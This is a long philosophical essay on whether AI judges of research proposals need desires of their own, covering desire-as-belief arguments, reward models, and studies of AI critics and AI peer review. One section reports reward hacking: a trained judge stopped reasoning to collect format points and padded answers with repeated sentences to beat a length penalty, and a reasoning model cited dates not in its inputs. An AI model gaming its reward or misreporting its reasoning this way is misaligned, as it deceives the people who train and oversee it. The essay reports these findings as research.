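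*Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations* raises another difficulty. We can criticise a belief, moral or not, for going against the evidence, but we can't criticise a desire for that. The paper suggests that a non-cognitivist might solve this by rethinking how desire and belief are related. When a team complains that an AI judge ignored the pilot results in its ranking, the team is assuming that evidence could show the ranking to be wrong, as it could a belief.

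### Desires as beliefs about value

Someone who is convinced by both sides can say that evaluative judgments are beliefs and that some of these beliefs are desires. Gregory favours a view of this kind, on which wanting to do something just is believing that you have a reason to do it. This would explain how the belief can move you, and why Jane's judgment about Jeff doesn't move her, since it is about his reasons, not hers. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, objects that the view makes desires more sensitive to evidence than they are. Many of us go on wanting things after learning that we have no reason to pursue them. Gregory also describes a more modest version in which reflective desires are beliefs but appetites are not.

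The version that Lewis attacked is simpler and covers anything a person might want to be true. Let C be a rational person's credence, meaning her degree of belief, and V the degree to which she wants something, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let A be any statement and A° the statement that it is good that A. The thesis is then

V(A) = C(A°)

The funded project from the last section shows what goes wrong. If A is the statement that the project gets funding, A and A° start out independent. Learning that at least one of them is true rules out the case where both are false.

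| Case | Probability at first | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The project gets funding, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The project gets funding, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The project gets no funding, but funding would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The project gets no funding, and funding would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first C(A°) is 1/2, both overall and given A. After the new information, C(A°) is 2/3, but given A it is still 1/2, because the cases in which the project gets funding are still evenly divided. According to the thesis, she should now want the funding to degree 2/3, and then to degree 1/2 once she learns that the project has got it. Lewis assumed that learning A shouldn't change how much she values A. If so, the thesis holds before the new information and fails after it, even though she has only revised her beliefs by the standard rule.

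Some critics reject that assumption. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), point out that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, which Richard Jeffrey developed. Jeffrey measured how much someone wants a thing by how welcome the news of it would be, compared with what she already expects. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will survive barely changes what you expect. On this measure, your desire for something approaches neutral as you become certain of it. The last section instead measured desire by how well things would go if A were true, which makes Lewis's assumption natural.

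Others keep the assumption and change the thesis. Huw Price proposed that she should want A to the degree that she thinks it good *given A*, or V(A) = C(A°|A). In the example this value stays at 1/2, so the conflict disappears. Lewis replied that Price's thesis amounts to saying that there is one objective good which all rational people want. He agreed that this contradicts Hume, but thought it was the wrong way to oppose him because it makes everyone's ultimate desires the same.

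In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues that Lewis's table begs the question. If the thesis is true, an agent's credence in A° has to equal her credence that things are good given A, so the two statements can't be independent in the way the table assumes. Lewis could appeal to his earlier result, which was meant to show that no statement's probability always matches a conditional probability, but Campbell notes that this would be a new argument and that philosophers still dispute the result.

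The simple thesis has a worse problem that doesn't depend on any of this. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and just as certain about Bob, so your credence in each case is close to 1. But you want both of them saved about twice as much as you want either one saved, and no credence can be twice as high as a number close to 1. With six friends in the water, the thesis would limit your credence that it would be good to save any particular one to about 1/6.

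Judgments of promise have the same structure, because being sure that a project would be good doesn't settle how good it would be. John Broome replaces credence with expectation. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), he holds that a rational person wants a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, and that Hume's followers and opponents can both accept this. If a larger test set has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and the study of the defended model a 20% chance of being worth 100, and both are otherwise worth nothing, their expected values are 9 and 20. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* contains a proof that Broome's proposal can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson believe the proposal can be made consistent with decision theory if the meaning of a statement about value is allowed to shift.

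Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, rely on a similar shift. Lewis's proof assumes that A° is the same statement for everyone at all times. If "good" depends on the speaker's state of mind, for example because "this is good" means "I approve of this", then A° can change as the speaker's beliefs change, and the proof fails. The drawback is that two reviewers who disagree about a proposal are each describing their own approval, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit think this is acceptable where people assume they are like-minded, because a difference in approval then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

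Lewis's result probably doesn't threaten a model that only has beliefs about what other people value, since the result concerns a match between a person's desires and her own beliefs. If A° means "the team would value the funding", the model's credence in A° can go from 1/2 to 2/3 and back to 1/2 through ordinary learning. The model has no desire that this credence must match, so these changes don't create a contradiction.

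The result does matter for an AI whose designers wanted it to desire things exactly as strongly as it believed that people valued them. Bradley and Stefánsson note that A° can be read as a statement about what some agent desires, and their drowning example would apply to such a system as it does to us. The designers would do better to have it weigh how much people value each outcome. Lewis's reasoning also suggests that a model that predicts people may go wrong if it infers how much a researcher wants a project from her belief that the project is good.

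### Judging on someone else's word

However much a system knows about other people's values, it may still not be in a position to make some evaluative judgments. In the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980), Richard Wollheim stated what philosophers now call the acquaintance principle: judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and one person can pass them on to another only within very narrow limits, if at all. If a friend with excellent taste tells you that a film is beautiful, you may believe her and buy a ticket, but it would be odd to tell someone else "it's beautiful" before you have seen it.

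Philosophers disagree about why it is odd to call a film beautiful when you haven't seen it and are relying on what others say. Perhaps you can't learn that a film is beautiful from testimony, or perhaps you can, but some rule forbids asserting it on that basis. A non-cognitivist would say instead that calling the film beautiful expresses a response to it that you haven't had.

None of these explanations requires a preference in the sense that matters for a research judge. Kant held that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning it doesn't depend on wanting the object to exist. If scientific promise were like beauty, an AI might need something like the experience of being struck by an idea to recognize it, which would be a serious obstacle for a system that has no experiences. But the AI still wouldn't need to want anyone to pursue the idea.

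Judging promise depends much less on first-hand acquaintance than judging beauty does. A foundation officer with no training in physics can say that a line of work is promising because three good referees told her so, and nobody finds this strange. Judgments of promise can also be checked against later results. One failed project doesn't prove that it was unpromising, but a reviewer whose favourites never succeed loses her authority, whereas no experiment could discredit a judge of paintings. A good summary of a proposal can also convey most of its promise, while no summary conveys the beauty of a poem. Even if first-hand acquaintance were necessary, a model that has read a proposal has the same access to it as any other reviewer, because a proposal is a document.

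Scientists speak of elegant theories and beautiful experiments, and Wollheim's principle may well apply to those remarks. Someone who has spent years in the lab may also have a feel for which experiments will work that a model can't get from text. But that feel is valuable because it is evidence about what will work, and that person can tell others her conclusion. A reviewer who relies on testimony does lose independence, however. If a model's verdict only repeats what the field already thinks, a team that counts it as an extra vote is counting the same opinion twice.

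### Value as what people would value

So far, beliefs about what people value have looked like a substitute for beliefs about what is good, but on one kind of cognitivist theory the two are the same. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, proposes that values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He argues that valuing something is desiring to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means we have thoroughly imagined what it would be like. "We" refers to the speaker and people with similar dispositions.

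If Lewis is right, the judgment that stopping prompt injection would be valuable is a belief about human psychology. He calls his theory internalist because it ties value to motivation by definition, but the motivation is that of the people who would do the valuing. An outsider could have a true belief about their motivation without sharing it. The same is true of Wollheim's requirement if we apply it here, because only the valuers need to be acquainted with the thing, and the outsider just has to know how they would respond.

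According to Smith (2009), to judge something desirable is to believe that you yourself would want it if you were fully rational. It isn't clear how this applies to a system with no desires, because there may be no fact about what it would want if it were fully rational. A model could still believe that the team would want the attack-inventing project if they thought it through. On Smith's analysis, this belief isn't quite the judgment that the project is desirable, but it is what an adviser most needs to know.

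If judging something good means predicting what people would value under ideal conditions, a judge with no preferences of its own can also disagree with the majority. Citation counts and reviewers' votes reflect what people value now. A model might believe that the three-person team was undervaluing the study of the defended model because none of them had imagined what a successful result would let them build. It would then be disagreeing with all three. It would need good evidence, and the team would need some way to check the claim. But the disagreement would be about the team's own values and wouldn't require the model to have any.

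This works only if there is a fact about what people would value. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) discusses the possibility that we would not all respond alike. The safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues recorded sometimes disagreed because they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Some of those differences might disappear if the researchers had thought longer and imagined more. If some remained, a model could accurately predict how each researcher would rank the proposals, but there would be no single answer for it to find, and somebody would have to decide whose weights to use.

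## How a reward model scores ideas

When researchers weigh the merits of a proposal differently, engineers usually combine their judgments with a reward model. The model learns from people's comparisons to give each output a single score, without anyone specifying how much each merit counts. The people who made most of the comparisons have the most influence on the scores. Reward models seem to show that a system can evaluate things without wanting anything, although engineers then use the scores to change how other models behave, and a state used to bring things into line with it looks much more like a desire.

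### From a pair of proposals to a score

Suppose a language model has written two proposals for a four-month project on prompt injection. A rater reads both and marks the one she prefers. Her label doesn't record why she prefers it or by how much.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how engineers fit that number to the labels. They borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that people prefer item i to item j with probability

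P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If we write each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can be any number, this becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

If the model gives the first proposal a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since e^−0.8 is about 0.45, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + 0.45), or 69%.

Training compares this prediction with her label. The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice. The loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if she chose the first proposal, and −ln 0.31, about 1.17, if she chose the second.

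The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. If the rater chose the first proposal, the program raises its score and lowers the other, each in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, here 0.31. If an update moved each score by half that amount, the scores would become about 1.36 and 0.24, and the predicted probability would rise to 75%. If she had chosen the second proposal, the program would have lowered the first score and raised the second, each in proportion to 0.69. In a real model, the update changes parameters that affect the score of every text, which is how the model learns to score proposals that nobody has compared.

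Suppose a hundred raters compare the same two proposals and 69 of them choose the first. If the model predicts a 0.69 chance that the first wins, the upward pushes on the first proposal's score add up to 69 × 0.31 and the downward pushes to 31 × 0.69, so they cancel. The scores therefore settle where the predicted probability matches the share of raters who chose the first. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes the training as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

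### What the number measures

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If we add 10 to both proposals' scores, they become 11.2 and 10.4, and the prediction is still 69%. The loss is also unchanged, so the labels can't determine which pair of scores is right. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the labels also don't determine how scores on different topics compare.

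Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how the reward model compares ideas, so a score of −2 doesn't indicate aversion or a score of 11 enthusiasm, and neither measures the strength of a desire. That alone doesn't show that the scores aren't preferences, because the numbers decision theorists assign to people's preferences usually have no natural zero either.

Differences between scores are harder to interpret as desires, because they measure how reliably people choose one proposal over another, not how much they care. If every rater finds one proposal very slightly better, it wins every comparison, and training keeps pushing the two scores further apart. If raters are passionately but evenly split, the scores end up equal.

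Engineers could also record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If raters grade each answer from 1 to 5, the difference between the grades can set the margin by which the winner's score must exceed the loser's. Meta used such a margin for its language model Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models grew. According to the textbook, engineers usually reduce the grades to a winner and a loser.

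*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other limitations of the method. The method doesn't allow for ties, reduces every quality to one number, and tends to give longer answers higher scores. It also assumes that preferences never form a cycle, although people's choices can. Because a reward model gives each output one number, its as-if preferences are perfectly consistent even when its raters' choices formed a cycle. Consistency is therefore very weak evidence that a judge wants anything.

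A proposal's score also doesn't depend on the other proposals under consideration. Two nearly identical proposals can both score highly, even though the second is worth almost nothing once the team has funded the first.

### Judges that write out a comparison

A generative reward model is a language model that compares answers in writing and then gives a verdict. The textbook reproduces a well-known prompt in which the model must act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its evaluation, and finish with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. Engineers often use such judges because human labels are expensive, but these judges tend to do worse on reward model tests than models that output a score directly.

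A generative judge looks more like a human critic than a scoring layer does, and changing its standard doesn't require retraining, because the standard is in the instructions. Its explanation may not reveal what it cares about, however, because experiments described below suggest that the explanation often doesn't produce the verdict.

### Reward, value and policy

Engineers use reward models mainly to train other models. The model being trained is called the policy, the part of a learning system that chooses what to do or say. Here, the policy writes research proposals. The reward model gives each finished proposal a score, called the reward signal. A training algorithm then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely and those that led to low scores less likely.

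"High" here means higher than expected. Some algorithms get the expectation from a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. Suppose the value function estimates halfway through a proposal that the finished text will score 0.7. If the score turns out to be 1.2, it is 0.5 higher than expected, and the algorithm makes the words in the second half more likely. If the score is 0.3, the algorithm makes them less likely. Adding a constant to every reward changes the expectation by the same amount, so it makes no difference here either.

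| Component | What it does | What the training program treats as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Attaches a number to one finished output | Nothing, since the program takes the number as given |
| Reward model | Scores outputs by how likely people are to prefer them | A gap between predicted and actual choices |
| Value function | Estimates the reward to come from an unfinished output | A gap between the estimate and the reward that arrives |
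| Policy | Writes the output | An output that earns less than expected |

Despite its name, the value function only forecasts the score that the reward model will give. If it predicts a high score for an awful proposal and the reward model gives one, the forecast is correct. The forecast also depends on the policy, because a promising first half gets a lower estimate if the policy usually writes a bad ending.

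*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows how small the difference between a reward model and a value function can be. Ordinary training uses only the score at the end of a text, and the scores the model produces earlier are mostly noise. Nikulkov added two terms to the loss that pull each earlier score towards the expected final score. The largest model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from only the first half of each then rose from 60% to 89%, and its accuracy on whole answers was unchanged. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and then partly recovered as the later numbers came out right. In training a policy, one such model could serve as both reward model and value function, with no loss of quality and 27% less peak memory.

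Nikulkov warns that these running scores estimate how an answer will turn out once the policy has finished it, not the quality of the part already written. Similarly, a judge who calls an unfinished research project promising is partly predicting what the people working on it will do next.

Of the four components, only the policy acts, so it is the best candidate for having desires. But it may write proposals that score well merely out of habits left by training, without any desire for a high score. The reward signal doesn't represent anything by itself, any more than a mark on an essay does, but the reward model is a harder case.

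### One score, two uses

The direction of fit of a reward model's scores seems to depend on how engineers are using them. While people are labelling pairs, the scores are supposed to match their choices, and the training program corrects the scores when they don't. When engineers later train a policy, they usually hold the reward model fixed and use its scores as the standard for the policy's proposals. If the proposals score badly, the program changes the policy.

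Nothing inside the reward model changes when engineers start using its scores to train a policy, which is a reason to doubt that its state turns from a belief into a desire. Suppose an engineer puts a minus sign in front of the score in the training program. The policy will learn to write the proposals that people would like least, while the reward model still gives every proposal the same score as before. If the reward model had wanted good proposals, its desire should have counted against this, but whether the policy seeks or avoids high scores depends on a line of code outside the reward model. Engineers can also use the same score to pick the best of several drafts, without training anything.

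A second possibility is that the state is both a belief and a desire, like the bee's representation in Millikan's theory, because the score describes people's preferences and directs what the policy writes. But the bee's representation guides the bee itself, whereas a reward model's score guides another model, and only after someone connects the two.

A reward model's score is better described as a belief-like state that another component uses as an aim, much as someone might use a shop's inventory as a shopping list. The score may not be a belief in the full sense, since a reward model that only outputs numbers has no apparent aim to get them right. But its scores are supposed to track what people choose, and training corrects them when they don't.

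The reward model, the training algorithm and the policy together might want high-scoring proposals. Human desires could work in the same way. Perhaps one part of the brain predicts how good things will be and another part pursues whatever gets a high prediction, and we still say that the whole person wants those things. It is reasonable to say that the combined system wants high-scoring proposals, since it keeps changing until its outputs score well. But that doesn't show that judging requires wanting, because the reward model reached its full accuracy before anyone connected it to a policy.

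Generative judges are harder to classify because engineers often train them by reinforcement learning too. Such a judge is a scorer when it trains another model and a policy during its own training. Any aim it acquires in its own training would depend on what was rewarded. If it was rewarded for every correct verdict, any resulting aim would be the neutral one of answering correctly.

### A judge trained on citations

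Tong and colleagues trained a judge of this kind, called Scientific Judge, on their matched pairs of papers. In each pair, the more-cited paper leads by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own count. The judge reads both titles and abstracts with their publication dates, reasons in writing, and names the paper it predicts has more citations. It is never prompted to say which paper is better. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

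Each pair was tested in both orders, and an answer counted only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The larger judge scored 82.7% on 1,000 pairs, compared with 69.7% for the same model before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4, the strongest general model tested. (The project's web page gives an older figure of 80.6%.) The lead over GPT-5.4 is about 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. The gain from training is much less likely to be chance. A judge trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics. The main judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period, but only 70.6% on 160 pairs of biology preprints.

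The judge then became a reward model for an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. Given a recent, highly cited paper, the generator wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. A smaller version of the judge compared every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. So the study used citations to train the judge, and the judge's verdicts to train the generator.

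Three strong language models picked the trained generator's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers instead used an ordinary language model with no training on citations as the reward model, the trained generator still won 73% of the time. Most of the improvement thus came from training against a language model's comparisons, and a smaller part from the reward model's training on citations. The three evaluating models also used the same criterion as the reward model, which was which idea would get more citations. An idea that language models rate highly for bad reasons would therefore have done well in both training and evaluation. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

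The main objection to this method, raised by Trehan and Chopra, is that citations measure visibility. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, agree, and add that citations take years to accumulate and aren't available to reviewers deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. How much the visibility problem harms the judge depends on what it can learn from a title and abstract. If a paper drew attention only because its author is famous, and nothing in the text reveals that, the fame only adds noise to the labels. But the judge may learn to reward visibility if it leaves traces in the text, such as a fashionable topic or the vocabulary of a well-known group.

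Tong and colleagues tested some of this with 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and from the same three months and subfield, and 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics. Training improved the two main judges by 8 to 12 percentage points on these sets. An author's fame or the popularity of a broad topic can't explain those gains. The pairs don't control for venue, though, and within a narrow topic one phrasing may still be more fashionable than another.

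Tests on other measures gave mixed evidence that the judge recognizes quality. Without further training, it picked the paper with the higher peer-review scores 88.5% of the time, which suggests that it had learned something about quality. But those pairs matched a conference's best-rated submissions with its worst-rated, typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale, and the untrained model already scored 76.8%. The judge also picked the paper that had drawn more attention online 86.3% of the time. Good papers may attract citations, high ratings and attention alike, but these results don't show that the judge can separate merit from popularity.

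Gong and colleagues propose journals' publication records as a better source of training data. They reduced articles in eight social sciences to short pitches containing only the research question and theoretical framing, then trained models to predict which of four tiers the publishing journal belonged to. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of journal editors and board members who read the same pitches, and an average of 31.1% for leading general models.

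The small model doesn't necessarily have better taste than the editors. The correct answer was the journal's tier, so an editor who thought a pitch from a top journal was dull was marked wrong. Journals also accept articles for their methods and results, which the pitches left out. Journal tier is also a measure of prestige, so this method shares one of the faults of citations, in a more direct form. Gong and colleagues call the tiers an institutional proxy for a field's judgment and don't claim that they are the truth about quality.

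Both studies produced a judge that captures a community's habits of selection more accurately than most of its members could describe them. Neither study needed the judge to share the community's enthusiasm. The judges also inherit the community's mistakes, and a belief about what a field will reward is no reason to think the field is right.

### Forecasting which idea will work

A judge can also learn from results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which record how well methods score on benchmarks. A language model wrote a description of each idea, leaving out results and author names, and the researchers checked the test set by hand. The task was to predict which idea in each pair had scored better on a given benchmark.

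Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20% of the test pairs right in both orders. After direct training on the answers it got 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training used benchmarks for language tasks, and the advantage disappeared on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 46.0%. Most of the trained models also tended to favour the newer idea in the easiest pairs. The researchers suspect that newer ideas are better more often, in which case favouring them would be a sensible rule of thumb but would show little insight into the ideas.

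These labels don't record any rater's preferences. People's values enter earlier, when they decide to build a particular benchmark and care who does well on it, and the model has no part in that decision. If the team only wanted a higher score on a given test of its defence, forecasts like these would be all the judgment it needed, but they would be little help in deciding whether the test was worth improving on.

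The researchers also trained versions that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Those trained by reinforcement learning scored about 69% to 73% on the main test, below the version that only named a winner. Gong and colleagues likewise found that direct training beat reinforcement learning with written reasoning in management. One of the reasoning versions did better than the direct one on an independent set of ideas, with 67.5% against 63.4%. But that same version had drifted into justifying its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, even when neither description contained a date. A judge's written reasoning can therefore be only loosely tied to its verdict, and its explanations are likely to include some values that it made up afterwards.

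### When a policy exploits the score

One of the reasoning versions learned to exploit its reward, which was 3 points for a correct answer, minus 3 for a wrong one, and up to 1 point for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Partway through training, it stopped writing any reasoning but kept the format and still received the format points. The researchers added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, and the model then repeated three or four sentences until it reached that length before answering. Engineers call this reward hacking. This reward was a fixed rule, but learned reward models can lead to the same behaviour.

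Suppose a reward model has picked up the common bias towards length. The honest proposal from the earlier example still scores 1.2. The policy then produces a padded proposal that raters would place at 0.4, but the reward model gives it 2.0. The model now predicts that 69% of people would prefer the padded proposal, when only 31% would. One such error matters little if people only use the scores to sort existing proposals. It matters more in training a policy, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring texts include a disproportionate number that the reward model overrates. As the policy gets better at earning reward, it may also produce texts less like those raters have judged, where the reward model's errors have never been corrected.

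While raters are supplying labels to a reward model, their choices will eventually contradict an error in its scores. Once the reward model is fixed, the mismatch between its scores and people's preferences can grow without changing the scores. Engineers limit the damage by keeping a copy of the policy from before training and penalising the new policy for drifting too far from it. This keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

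A critic can argue that the reward model went wrong because it didn't care about the problem. A mentor who wants prompt injection solved would not be fooled by padding for long, because she cares about the defence and uses the score only as a means to it. She would ask what the extra pages add, and after a few long, empty proposals she would read long proposals differently, whereas the reward model scores the thousandth padded proposal as highly as the first.

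The argument identifies a real difference, but it confuses a lack of caring with a false estimate. The reward model's immediate fault is that it wrongly estimates what people would prefer. Fresh labels on padded proposals would correct this without giving the model any stake in prompt injection. Caring also doesn't protect a judge who has the same false belief. A foundation officer who desperately wants a cure for a disease may be easier to fool with an impressive application than an indifferent accountant, because she hopes it is true.

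The mentor also has a motive to look for her own mistakes. Looking for them does seem to require something like a desire, or at least a procedure that has the same effect. But the motive that helps is again a neutral one, wanting to judge correctly. A judge with that aim would notice that a text was unlike anything it had learned from, lower its confidence, and ask for a human opinion. Designers can also put the checking outside the judge by having people regularly rate the policy's newest outputs and retraining the reward model on their ratings.

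Sometimes the error comes from the raters. If they prefer padded proposals when they read in a hurry, the reward model is accurate and the policy is exploiting the raters' preference. Correcting this requires a judge that can disagree with the labels it was trained on. The judge could do so if it had a belief about what the raters would choose with time to read carefully, as in Lewis's ideal conditions. A model trained only to predict hurried choices has no such belief. To form one, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as the choices of raters who have carried out the proposals they picked.

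## Critique and the prediction of what experts prefer

A reward model could show the prompt-injection team which proposal people would probably prefer, but the team needs a critic to learn what to change in either. Suppose the researchers behind the attack-inventing proposal plan to train the attacker, strengthen the defence against it, and then test the defence on new attacks from the same attacker. A good critic will point out that a high score would show only that the defence stops familiar kinds of attack, so the team would still have the problem it started with.

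### The parts of a critique

The critic first has to find the fault, a factual task that requires reading the plan correctly and knowing how such tests go wrong. To judge how serious the fault is, the critic has to forecast how far the test will overstate the defence's strength and weigh how much that overstatement matters, which depends on what the team is trying to do. It matters little if they only want to compare two versions of the defence, but a great deal if they want to promise customers that it is safe.

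The critic must also decide whether to mention the fault, because it is rarely certain and readers have limited patience. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, b the benefit to the team of hearing about a real fault, and c the cost of chasing an imaginary one. Mentioning it is worthwhile if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c)

If hearing about a real fault saves the team 20 days and a false alarm wastes one, the critic should mention anything with more than about a 5% chance of being real. If a false alarm wastes 10 days, the threshold rises to one in three. A critic that knows how the team values these savings and losses doesn't need its own values for them. But it can't avoid using some values, because any habit of speaking up or staying silent implies a ratio between the two.

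Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) divided the work in a similar way in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models at OpenAI to summarise texts, predict whether a summary had a flaw, name a flaw, and judge whether a criticism was valid and helpful. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The critique combines a fact about the story with a judgment that the fact is important enough to include in the summary, and the model learned to make such judgments from people's critiques.

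People found about 50% more flaws when they had the models' critiques to help them. The models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. The models may simply have been unable to put the fault into words, whereas we might suspect a human reviewer who kept quiet about a known fault of protecting somebody.

### Missed faults and invented ones

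OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, so they already knew at least one bug that a good critique should find. On code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

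McAleese and colleagues saw that a list of known bugs isn't enough to decide which critique is better. One critique might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another makes only two minor complaints, both true. They therefore asked contractors to rate separately whether each critique missed anything severe, caught the known bug, and contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. The contractors also gave each critique an overall rating, with instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise ones. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

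The designers kept direct control over how much the critic would say. For each piece of code, a search program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of

reward score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique of two passages has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique of five passages scores 0.5. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the program picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 2.0, so it picks the longer one. Longer critiques tend to catch more real bugs but also to include more invented ones, so the length bonus, which an engineer sets, has much the same effect as the ratio between b and c. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones, because they could strike out comments they didn't believe.

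### AI reviewers in 2026

AI critics have since been used on real scientific papers. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but also 0.38 points higher on overemphasising minor issues. The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from the AI, so their expectations may have affected both results.

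Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was if correct, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

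The best human reviewer of each paper was right 92% of the time, and the AI reviewers 82% to 86% of the time. But the scientists rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant, with averages from 1.53 to 1.61 out of 2, compared with 1.39 for the best human. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's. The rules may explain some of this, because they limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers made almost nine on average, and a reviewer limited to five is likely to leave out minor points such as typos.

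The scientists complained most often that the AI reviews were too severe. Of their 260 comments on weaknesses, 54 concerned ignorance of a field's norms and 46 concerned demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Another 37 described plain misreadings, where the AI said the paper lacked something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, when the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction.

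GPT-5.2 made the other kind of complaint about a particle physics paper, objecting that the researchers had not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce their analysis. This was true, but the scientist rating the comment called it irrelevant because teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internally. The model seems to have applied a general standard of open science to a field with a different one. Both standards come from people, and telling the model how CERN works could correct its mistake about which one physicists apply.

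If a critic learns its weights only from a field's habits, its reviews will never include a reformer's objection to those habits, such as that CERN ought to publish more. But the reformer also applies a standard, and a team can supply it by asking the model to review the paper as an advocate of open science would.

Whether scientists agree much more about which criticisms are correct than about which are significant depends on how agreement is measured. When two scientists independently rated the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 86% of the time and about its significance 60% of the time. However, most criticisms were correct, so two scientists who ticked "correct" at their usual rate without reading anything would agree about 80% of the time. The corresponding figure for significance, which had three levels, is about 42%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement,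 is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82 and 0.44.

Human reviewers also differ widely in what they mention. Only about 26% of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another reviewer's report on the same paper. The AI reviewers resembled one another far more, and 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for humans. A team that asks three AI critics therefore gets much less than three independent opinions.

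How many criticisms an AI makes seems to depend heavily on its instructions. Kim and colleagues built an automated version of their test, in which a language model rates the criticisms and agrees with the scientists about as often as the scientists agree with each other. With a limit of five criticisms, GPT-5.4 made 3.6 on average, and 94% of them were correct, significant and well supported. But it raised only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made. With a limit of fifteen, it made 7.4 criticisms, 95% of them good, and covered 42% of the human points. The lower limit had excluded valid criticisms even though the model usually stopped before reaching it. GPT-5.4 apparently treats the limit as a hint about how much criticism its readers want, rather than applying a fixed threshold of its own.

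Human critics who care about a subject probably look harder for faults, but tiredness and other work limit how much they check. One of the scientists was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked a paper's mathematics against its code, and admitted to rarely doing this because it takes so long. The AI reviewers were thorough in checks that a human critic would need motivation to do, but weak in judgments that a human critic bases on years of experience in a field.

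### How TASTE found its right answers

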